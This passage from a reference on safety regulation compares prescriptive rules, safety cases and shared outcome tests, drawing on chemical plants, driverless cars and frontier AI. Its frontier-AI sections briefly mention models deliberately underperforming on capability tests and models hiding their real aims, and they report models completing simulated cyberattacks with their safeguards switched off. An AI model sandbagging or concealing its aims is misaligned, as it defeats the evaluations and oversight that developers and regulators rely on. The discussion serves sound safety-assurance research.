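If every company has to use the same method, none can gain an advantage by choosing a flattering one. When two results differ, it is more likely because the systems differ. The Netherlands adopted a prescribed calculation method for plants that handle dangerous substances partly for this reason. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective.

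Fixed rules also take less time to check. With a fixed limit on closing times, an inspector could test a valve in minutes. Steinzor reports that the American offshore regulator had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 facilities, or one for every 64. A consultant estimated that the safety case for a medium-sized North Sea platform is 390 to 610 pages long. If every American facility had one of that length, each inspector would be responsible for 25,000 to 39,000 pages.

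A precise rule is also easier to enforce. At Texas City, BP could not have dismissed the relief valve standard as a recommendation if a rule had required existing valves to meet it.

### What it costs, and how its supporters reply

An inspector who only has to check simple things may miss more important ones. Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, a few weeks before it exploded. Lord Cullen, whom Steinzor quotes, found their inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". He blamed this partly on a persistent shortage of inspectors and poor guidance. Supporters of prescription could offer to fix both problems, but Cullen also doubted whether that type of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety.

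Fixed rules also go out of date, and some are mistaken from the start. Zotov describes an offshore regulation on water for fighting fires that seemed sensible but proved counter-productive, because directing the available water to where it mattered would have worked much better. Supporters of prescription can reply that safety cases go out of date too. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old military aircraft described the design but left out wear. In 2005 Britain relaxed its offshore rules, requiring companies to review their safety cases every five years instead of every three. When a regulator corrects a fixed rule, the correction at least applies to every company at once.

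Companies may also improve their results on a prescribed measure while neglecting the risk behind it. If a regulator published the 10,000 scenarios that a driverless car must pass, a developer could tune its software to those scenarios and improve it little elsewhere. Supporters of prescription can answer that the regulator could keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly, and that a company free to choose its own measure can pick one on which it already does well. This is a good reply where the regulator knows enough to write the test, but secrecy doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

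Finally, a company that followed the prescribed method can blame the regulator after an accident. Steinzor's answer is legal liability, which would give the company a reason to look beyond the rules. Another answer is to combine fixed rules with a general duty to reduce risk. Wilkinson points out that Lord Cullen recommended both prescriptive and goal-setting rules after Piper Alpha. Britain and Australia have both kinds.

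## The case for a common structure with free methods

A regulator can also combine the two approaches inside the safety document itself. It fixes the parts that readers need in order to compare documents, and each company fills those parts by whatever methods it likes. The fixed parts would be:

- the claim that every company has to support, such as "our taxis have fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers on the same streets"
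- the meaning of the terms in the claim, such as "injury crash"
- the acceptance criterion
- a list of what the company must disclose, including its assumptions, its failed tests and the weaknesses it knows about.

European rail law similarly fixes the ways a company may show that a risk is acceptable but leaves the analysis to the company.

A common structure with free methods lets companies use what they know about their own systems, but stops them from choosing a claim that makes them look good. The regulator needs to know enough to write the claim and the criterion, which takes less knowledge than writing the tests. The main danger is that two safety cases with the same headings may look more alike than their evidence is.

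### Two ways to lay out an argument

Two notations for safety arguments came into use in the 1990s, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is the simpler one. The pressurised tank from the beginning of this reference shows how a writer builds a CAE diagram from the top down:

1. Write the main claim: the tank will not burst if the pump controller fails.
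2. Break it into three smaller claims, about the strength of the tank, the opening of the relief valve and the flow of gas.
3. State the argument that joins them: if all three are true, the pressure can't reach the 20 bar needed to burst the tank.
4. Add any side claim that the argument needs. Here it is that nothing except the pump can raise the pressure.
5. Attach evidence, such as the valve test records, to each of the lowest claims.

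The side claim has no evidence yet, and it may be false, since a fire next to the tank would heat the gas and raise the pressure too. A reader could easily miss the lack of evidence in a page of prose, but in the diagram the side claim is a box with nothing under it.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has more kinds of box. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lists six: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications. One kind of arrow connects a goal to whatever supports it, and another connects it to the background a reader needs. The table shows the tank argument in both notations.

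| Part of the tank argument | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The tank will not burst if the pump controller fails | Claim | Goal |
| Show that the pressure can't reach 20 bar | Argument | Strategy |
| The relief valve opens at 15 bar | Smaller claim | Smaller goal |
| Valve test records | Evidence | Solution |
| Nothing except the pump can raise the pressure | Side claim | Assumption |
| The failed controller leaves the pump at full power | Part of the claim's wording | Context |
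| Why the writer argues from pressure and not from the tank's service record | Part of the argument's text | Justification |

GSN is common in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of the country's military aircraft had safety cases written in GSN.

Either notation helps an outsider find an unsupported claim, but doesn't determine what the claims are. Two taxi companies could draw flawless GSN diagrams, one with the goal "safer than human drivers" and the other with "meets our internal safety targets".

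### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a report that an identical tank burst at 18 bar. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if the valve test records came from an earlier model, the new valve may still work, but the records are now only weak evidence that it does.

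Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for making safety cases more rigorous, partly to counter the confirmation bias that worries Leveson. They want each step to be deductive wherever possible, meaning the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. That forces the writer to state side claims like the one about the pump. They also limit the writer to five kinds of step, such as splitting a claim into parts or replacing it with a claim about something similar.

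Evidence must also favour the claim over its opposite. One measure they recommend compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

(P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) ÷ (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

The result is 1 for evidence that could appear only if the claim were true, and 0 for evidence that is equally likely either way. For the test described earlier, which 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones pass, a pass scores 0.75 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.65. If the developer runs five such tests and reports only one that the system passed, the score falls to about 0.20. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on this. They think even rough answers, such as low, medium or high, help people judge evidence.

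Their longest example starts with a test report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the writer changes the claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". A critic then asks whether the testers could tell a right answer from a wrong one, and whether they tested the same software that will run in practice. Each question is a defeater, and the writer has to answer it with a new claim and new evidence.

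A case is finished when the team has dealt with every defeater it knows of and believes that no remaining doubt would change the conclusion. For AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) requires the team to either refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt, and treats the main claim as unsupported until then. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having a second team write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe, which is easier than writing the original case because one strong defeater is enough.

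A regulator comparing two finished cases would learn more from their lists of defeaters than from how confident their authors are. If the steps are deductive and the supporting claims are independent, confidence in the main claim is the product of the confidence in each supporting claim, so twenty claims at 99% each give about 82%. But Bloomfield and Rushby report a study of 12 proposed ways of calculating confidence, all of which could produce implausible results.

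Those lists are hard to compare. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out the reasons for raising or dismissing them. It proposes a standard 16-item card that includes who raised the defeater, which version of the system it concerns, what the team did about it and what risk remains. The card would also preserve rejected objections, so that an auditor could see what the team had considered. Gohar and colleagues have tried the card on two example systems but have not yet tested it with users. The card can't help with a defeater that nobody thought of or that a company decided not to write down.

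### UL 4600: a list of topics without a test

UL 4600 is an American standard for self-driving cars and other machines that move without human supervision. The current edition, the third, dates from March 2023 and added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, such as risk analysis, testing, data integrity and maintenance. It doesn't set pass/fail criteria or an acceptable level of risk, or require any particular technology.

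Each topic has a list of prompts, which are points for the safety case to cover. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes four grades of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. A developer may leave out a point that doesn't apply to its vehicle, but generally has to say why. For example, the developer of a delivery robot could leave out passenger behaviour and explain that the robot never carries passengers. An assessor can then tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. The lists are not exhaustive, and UL (2023) warns that meeting every requirement may not be enough to make a vehicle safe.

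Developers can choose their own methods throughout. The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) accepted any reasonable way of listing hazards but required the developer to keep a hazard log. Developers A and B could therefore find hazards in different ways and still give an assessor the same kind of record.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which developers keep measuring after the vehicle goes into service. Edge Case Research's *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) says these indicators are meant to show whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether data from the road look as expected. Suppose a safety case assumes that a car will meet an emergency vehicle once every 500 miles. If the fleet's logs show one every 100 miles, the developer has found a defeater and must revise the case,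 even if nobody has been hurt.

An independent assessor must check the safety case, but this is of limited help to outsiders. The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor can work for the developer and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts from the development team make the detailed technical assessment. The developer doesn't have to show the safety case to anyone outside the company, and the assessor's report gives the degree of conformance but not the contents of the case.

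UL 4600 thus provides a very thorough list of topics but leaves out two of the other fixed parts. Each developer decides how safe is safe enough, so two vehicles can both conform while meeting different criteria. A regulator could supply both missing parts by setting its own acceptance criterion and requiring developers to hand over their cases.

### Templates for frontier AI

Researchers have tried to give frontier AI something similar by writing templates, which are safety cases with the structure filled in and the evidence left blank. Many come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that made safety cases a research programme in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes an early sketch based on an inability argument, which is an argument that a model can't cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer lists dangerous abilities and gives evidence that the model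 lacks each one.

Goemans and colleagues, who work at the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, turned this into a detailed CAE template for cyberattacks. It has four stages:

1. **Objective.** The main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template splits this into known kinds of attack, which developers can test for, and new kinds, which they have to watch for after release.
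2. **Risk models.** Each describes an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps someone without technical skills to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.
3. **Proxy tasks.** The developer replaces the real attack with exercises in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. To set the pass mark, it needs to know how novices and apprentices score without the model's help.
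4. **Evaluation.** The developer shows that the model scores below the mark. It also has to show that its testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and that the model did not deliberately underperform.

The template lists defeaters at several stages. For example, a company eager to release its model may choose tasks the model is bad at, and government hackers may have secret data that would make the model more capable than it was in the tests. The template also marks some side claims as assumptions without evidence, including the claim that it lists all the main reasons a test might underestimate a model.

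The template's acceptance criterion is only the word "unacceptable". Goemans and colleagues avoided a number because they thought nobody could reliably check one, and it would make the case look more rigorous than the evidence allowed. They leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. That is candid, but it means two developers could complete the template with different standards in mind.

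An inability argument also stops working once a model can carry out the attack. The developer must then argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, or that the model can be trusted not to use the ability. Researchers at the institute have helped to sketch such arguments too. A regulator may therefore have to compare one developer's test scores with another's safeguards, as with developers A and B.

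*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (January 2026) tries to cover all these arguments with one set of reusable parts. It sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and combines them into four patterns, which deal with abilities discovered during testing, systems with no right answers to test against, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on thresholds. It also proposes a registry of checked safety cases so that oversight bodies can compare systems.

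The paper's review of 112 studies shows why a common structure might help. Many safety cases included a claim that a system was "no worse than" some baseline, but not whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe. Many gave no information about how recent, independent or repeatable their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release. To fill these gaps, the proposed template has compulsory entries for the comparison or threshold, the quality of the evidence, and the changes that would require a new check.

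The paper's own case study shows that a completed template can still contain a weak argument. An AI model replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. In a trial with 200 invented bids, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8%. The paper concludes that the AI can safely be adopted. But if these figures are shares of bids, the difference is less than half a bid. The acceptance limit was 5%, so a human-AI pair that was inconsistent 4% of the time would have passed despite being less consistent than the human pairs. Agreement also doesn't show that either reviewer was right. The template did make the limit and the comparison visible, so a reader can spot the problem.

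The paper also acknowledges a larger difficulty, which is that developers don't use standard evaluations, so outsiders struggle to verify or reproduce the results, and scattered records prevent objective comparison with industry baselines. If two developers enter scores from different tests on the same line of a template, the scores are no easier to compare. For AI, a common structure may therefore require some common tests, or at least a way to convert results from one test to another.

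### Have AI safety cases lost touch with safety engineering?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, written by researchers at the University of York and presented in 2026, argues that AI safety researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the established practice. Their cases are mostly made when a model is ready for release, and argue that tests found no dangerous ability. In other industries, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. The paper compares AI models with aircraft, which are safe because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

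The paper also finds the AI literature unclear about what counts as a hazard. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that pursues the wrong goal might do much less harm than that in one setting and much more in another, and it isn't obvious whether the fault is a hazard in both. Two developers who draw this line differently would produce lists of hazards that can't be compared.

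Another complaint is that the cyber template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, without an argument in between. The evidence is that the developer will monitor attacks, revise its safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. Even if the developer does all of this, a new attack could do great harm before anyone reacts. A written argument would have needed a side claim that the response would be fast enough. Goemans and colleagues list this problem as a defeater but don't resolve it.

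The York researchers want developers to start with a list of hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record the risk that remains along with the person who accepted it. For example, a developer can't remove everything about biological weapons from a model's training data, so it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add another safeguard because that training is imperfect, and have a named person decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The paper's worked example in GSN applies this approach to two hazards, weapons knowledge and models that hide their real aims. It divides the controls for each into those used during development, at release and afterwards.

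These records would make safety cases easier to compare, because a reader could look up the same hazard in each and see what the developer did about it. They wouldn't supply an acceptance criterion. The worked example's main goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with no limit on how likely that impact may be. The paper suggests using ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), partly because multiplying any chance of human extinction by its severity seems to give an infinite risk. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk, so even with ALARP someone has to decide what chance of catastrophe is low enough.

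### Developers A and B fill in one template

Suppose the city now gives both taxi developers a template with a fixed claim and criterion. Human drivers in the city have one injury crash per million miles, and each developer must show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate. A reports 10 injury crashes in 20 million miles, but it updated its software after 15 million. B reports no failures in 10,000 simulated scenarios. It estimates that its cars will meet a situation like the simulated ones once every 100 miles and that one failure in ten will injure someone.

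| Line in the template | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 injury crash per million miles | Fewer than 1 injury crash per million miles |
| Test result | 10 injury crashes in 20 million miles | No failures in 10,000 scenarios |
| Result for the current software | 2 injury crashes in 5 million miles | No failures in 10,000 scenarios |
| Upper limit per million miles, with 95% confidence | 0.85 for all miles, 1.26 for the current software | 0.3, if the side claims are true |
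| Side claims | The update did not make the cars less safe | The two estimates are right, the scenarios are typical, and the simulator predicts what happens on the road |
| Evidence for the side claims | None yet | None yet |

The template reveals a gap in A's case that wasn't visible in its headline figure. A meets the criterion over all its miles, but not over the miles driven with its current software. The crash rate has fallen slightly since the update, so the update doesn't seem to have made the cars worse, but A has driven too few miles since then to be sure. A can either drive at least 1.3 million more miles or explain why the earlier miles still count.

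B's upper limit is much lower than A's, but it depends entirely on the side claims. If difficult situations are ten times as common as B estimates, the limit rises to 3 and B fails. B's original claim didn't include this estimate. Now the regulator can see which figure to question first, and B can start collecting evidence for it.

Other gaps remain however carefully the developers fill in the template. The template has a line for the accuracy of B's simulator, but only a comparison with real driving can show whether the simulator is accurate. If B ran 12,000 scenarios and left 2,000 that went badly out of its report, an outsider would need access to the test logs to find out. Neither developer can list a hazard it hasn't thought of. Two reviewers may disagree about how much evidence a side claim needs.

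The template doesn't show which cars are safer, either. The figures 0.85 and 0.3 are upper limits that rest on different assumptions, so the lower one doesn't necessarily belong to the safer fleet. B could replace its assumptions with measurements by putting its cars on the road and counting difficult situations, failures and injuries. It would then be collecting the same kind of evidence as A.

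## The case for comparing results instead of documents

If developer B has to put its cars on the road and count injuries to prove its claim, a regulator could skip the argument and look at the count. Supporters of this approach would judge systems by what happens in use, or by one outside test that every system takes, and treat the developer's document as background. A crash count includes crashes from hazards that nobody thought of, which a safety case can't list. A developer can't improve the count by writing a better argument, and a regulator doesn't have to read hundreds of pages to understand it. Driverless cars are the best place to try this, because road crashes are common and Americans already collect data on them.

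### What American crash reports contain

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered companies to start reporting crashes. NHTSA says the crash notifications it received before then were limited and inconsistent across manufacturers. The current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), cover automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and brake but needs a driver who pays attention throughout.

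A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. It has five days to do so if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. The same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing, but since June 2025 only when an automated driving system was involved. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, criticised that change and said NHTSA should be strengthening the programme. Companies with automated driving systems must also send monthly reports of crashes that did more than $1,000 of damage, and of some that did less.

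Every company therefore uses the same form and the same definition of a crash, and NHTSA publishes most of what they send. An outsider can find out, for example, what share of each developer's reported crashes injured someone. But the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their fleets drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile had fallen. Anyone with only the crash reports would have seen the increase but not the falling rate. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would create a repository for safety data.

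Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. A reader needs all three to check a crash against a safety case.

Crash rates also depend on the roads. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 7.47 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where its cars drive, and 1.98 in Phoenix. A fleet that halved the human rate in San Francisco would still have nearly twice as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers in Phoenix.

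Some crashes are missing from the data. A driverless taxi's sensors pick up the slightest bump, but a carmaker may hear about a crash in a customer's car only through a complaint or a lawsuit. Human drivers report even less. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 60% of human drivers' crashes that cause only property damage and 32% of those that cause injuries. By contrast, 43% of the single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle collisions Waymo reported changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would make its cars look much more dangerous than they are.

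### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, publishes its own mileage. Its September 2026 update covers 271 million miles without a human driver (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,025. For serious crashes, the company claims a 95% reduction (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

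The reduction depends heavily on the type of crash. The table shows injury crashes, regardless of fault, over the 170.7 million miles Waymo's cars had driven by the end of 2025.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 262 | 10 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 102 | 57 | 44% |
| With a pedestrian | 66 | 5 | 92% |
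| With a cyclist | 46 | 7 | 85% |
| With a motorcycle | 31 | 6 | 81% |
| Single vehicle | 46 | 2 | 96% |

To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that the police don't hear about. Without this last step, the reduction in the 2025 data would be about 73% instead of 82%.

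Even the unit of counting can make a comparison misleading. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company that divides its fleet's crashes by its fleet's miles is measuring crashed vehicles per mile. If its vehicles crashed as often as average but it used 1.9 as its benchmark, it would look nearly 80% worse than average.

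The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and some people would rather compare driverless cars with sober, attentive drivers or with human taxi drivers. Waymo says there are no public figures for the miles those groups drive. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than for those from model years 2018 to 2021, so limiting the comparison to newer vehicles made little difference.

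Critics also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the results are weak evidence about other places, and that the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo has a good answer to this last objection. It replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off fell by 83%, about as much as injury crashes.

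Waymo also does the analysis itself, but it lets anyone download its mileage and the list of crashes it counted, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The size of the reduction depends on who counts and how, but it is large either way. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on the same streets.

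It is much harder to say whether Waymo's cars are safer than a competitor's. The competitor would have to publish its mileage too, and someone would have to adjust for the different streets the two companies drive on. Waymo quotes a chief researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety who hopes other companies will follow Waymo's example.

### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Injury crashes are common enough to count, but deaths are much rarer. By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that killed or seriously injured anyone, according to Waymo (2026). A typical human driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have had a 30% chance of no such crashes.

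We can use the same reasoning to work out how many miles are enough. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

Human drivers in the United States have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover the distance. Waymo's fleet now drives over 4 million miles a week and could cover it in about sixteen months.

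Each death in the record raises the distance needed:

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |

Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers may not pass on the first attempt. It would average 1.5 deaths in 272 million miles, so its chance of having none would be only 22%.

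Waymo's 271 million miles almost match the distance needed if no deaths occur, but they don't settle the question. The company doesn't publish a separate death rate because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The figure of 1.1 is also a national average that includes rural highways, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

Software updates make the problem worse. Suppose a developer with a fleet of Waymo's size replaced its software every three months. Each version would drive about 52 million miles, and if none of them involved a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be 5.8 per 100 million miles, over five times the human rate. No version would be in use long enough to show that it was as safe as human drivers on this measure. The same distance would be plenty for comparing injury crash rates, because human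 drivers would have about 200 injury crashes over it.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, since splitting them by version would leave too little data for each. It points out that its recent miles make up most of the total. But it judges the safety of a new version separately, before release, using internal acceptance criteria and a safety case. So even the company with the best crash record doesn't use that record alone to decide what is safe enough.

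Counting accidents hardly helps with rare disasters. Showing that a plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major accident each year would take about 300,000 years of operation without an accident. A thousand identical plants would take 300 years. A regulator can't wait that long for results when even one accident would be a catastrophe.

### One test for every developer

An outside body can get results sooner by giving every system the same test. NHTSA is still working out how to do this for driverless cars. It told Congress that it was researching ways to choose test scenarios, tests that mix real and virtual objects, and trip recorders that don't depend on the developer's own data (NHTSA, 2026).

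Frontier AI already has some common tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, divides an attack into 32 steps. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete the attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

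AISI also stated how many attempts it gave each model and how much text the model could process in each attempt, so readers can compare models from two developers in a way that the developers' own tests might not allow. Small differences could still be luck. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% on a separate set of difficult tasks. Each model would need about 2,000 independent attempts for readers to be confident that a gap of this size wasn't luck.

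In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI has published results on this range only for OpenAI's models, but expects to test other developers' models.

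The test conditions matter as much as the score. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that there was no security team to respond to the attack, and that a setup error had given the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is above about 78%. These runs did not test how it would do against a defended network.

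Outsiders can also use the result to check OpenAI's own risk rating. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and AISI's result is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Such a check would be even more valuable if a developer had rated its model too low, since a low rating can let it avoid stronger safeguards. But the test doesn't settle the rating by itself, because someone still has to argue that success in one simulated network without defenders predicts success against real targets, much as developer B has to argue that its simulator predicts what happens on the road.

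A shared test can supply only part of a developer's safety case. A test run with the safeguards off can't show whether they would prevent misuse, and a low score doesn't rule out success with more attempts or better tools. The developer also has to address hazards the test doesn't cover and explain why the result still applies after an update.

Common tests can also become too easy quickly. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Now that two models succeed every time, their success rates can't show which is more capable. AISI can build a harder range, but would then have to rerun the older models on it to compare them with the new ones. Any single test also has blind spots, which is one reason to have several bodies test the same model.

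## Do different methods give different answers about the same system?

Different organisations can test the same AI model, just as different teams can analyse the same industrial plant. If competent teams reach similar answers by different methods, a regulator can accept any of those methods. Otherwise, a company's result depends partly on which team it hired. European researchers have run experiments on this since 1988, mostly with chemical plants. They give every team the same information, let each choose its own methods, and compare the answers. Here, "method spread" means the highest answer divided by the lowest.

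The teams in these experiments mostly carry out quantitative risk analyses (QRAs), which estimate how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. Teams can differ at every step of a QRA, from listing the possible accidents and estimating how often each will occur to calculating how far the gas or fire would spread and how many people would die.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

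*Assessment of uncertainties in risk analysis of chemical establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the ASSURANCE project, in which seven teams from six countries analysed the same real plant, which stores ammonia, a toxic gas. The project ran from May 1998 to April 2001 and was partly funded by the European Commission. The teams included Britain's HSE, the consultancy DNV and the Dutch research organisation TNO. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia and ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, connected by pipes to the jointed loading arms through which ships and trucks deliver their cargo.

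All the teams received the same documents, visited the plant and saw the answers to each other's questions. The organisers invented the plant's surroundings to hide its identity, and they put more people nearby than really lived there.

The teams agreed fairly well about what could go wrong. They used very different methods to find hazards, and their lists differed in detail, but every team found the most important accidents. The teams disagreed much more about how often those accidents would happen.

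Some of this disagreement was about the plant itself, so the organisers fixed facts such as the length of each pipe, the hours it was in use and the number of deliveries a year. The six teams that had calculated frequencies then recalculated them. The table shows the method spread before and after, along with the spread in the distance at which the gas cloud could kill 1% of the people exposed to it.

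| Accident | Spread in frequency at first | Spread in frequency with agreed facts | Spread in lethal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch refrigerated pipe | 20,000 | 6 | 43 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 | 3 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 | 7 |
| Rupture of a ship's tank | 250 | 250 | 154 |
| Failure of a ship loading arm | 1,400 | 615 | 19 |
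| Failure of a truck loading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 | 3 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 | 7 |

### Where the differences came from

For the 10-inch pipe, nearly all the disagreement was about facts. The teams assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. One thought the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, and others thought it ran constantly. Once they agreed on 10 metres and 8,000 hours, the spread fell from 20,000 to 6. A regulator could remove differences like these without prescribing any method, by making each company state the facts it assumed and checking them at the plant.

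Using agreed facts did little to narrow the estimates for the truck loading arm. The new estimates still ranged from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ a year, or from once in 6.7 million years to once in 480 years. One team accounted for most of that range, and without it the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest. This team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a joint is defective, or someone connects the joint badly. It could find failure data only for the first cause and had to guess the other three, and its guesses added up to far more than the figure based on data.

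The outlier could still be right. Drivers make mistakes, and an analyst who counts only the failures in a database is in effect guessing that any missing from it are too rare to matter.

The estimates for a truck's tank moved further apart after the teams agreed on the facts, because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold, a change Lauridsen and colleagues don't explain. The other five estimates differ by a factor of 80. Estimates also differed because teams used different databases of failure data, and some took different numbers from the same one.

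The distances varied for other reasons. If a ship's tank bursts, some of the ammonia dissolves in the water and some evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%, and their estimates of the lethal distance ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The science was unsettled, so a rule that fixed one percentage would have made the teams agree without making any of them more likely to be right.

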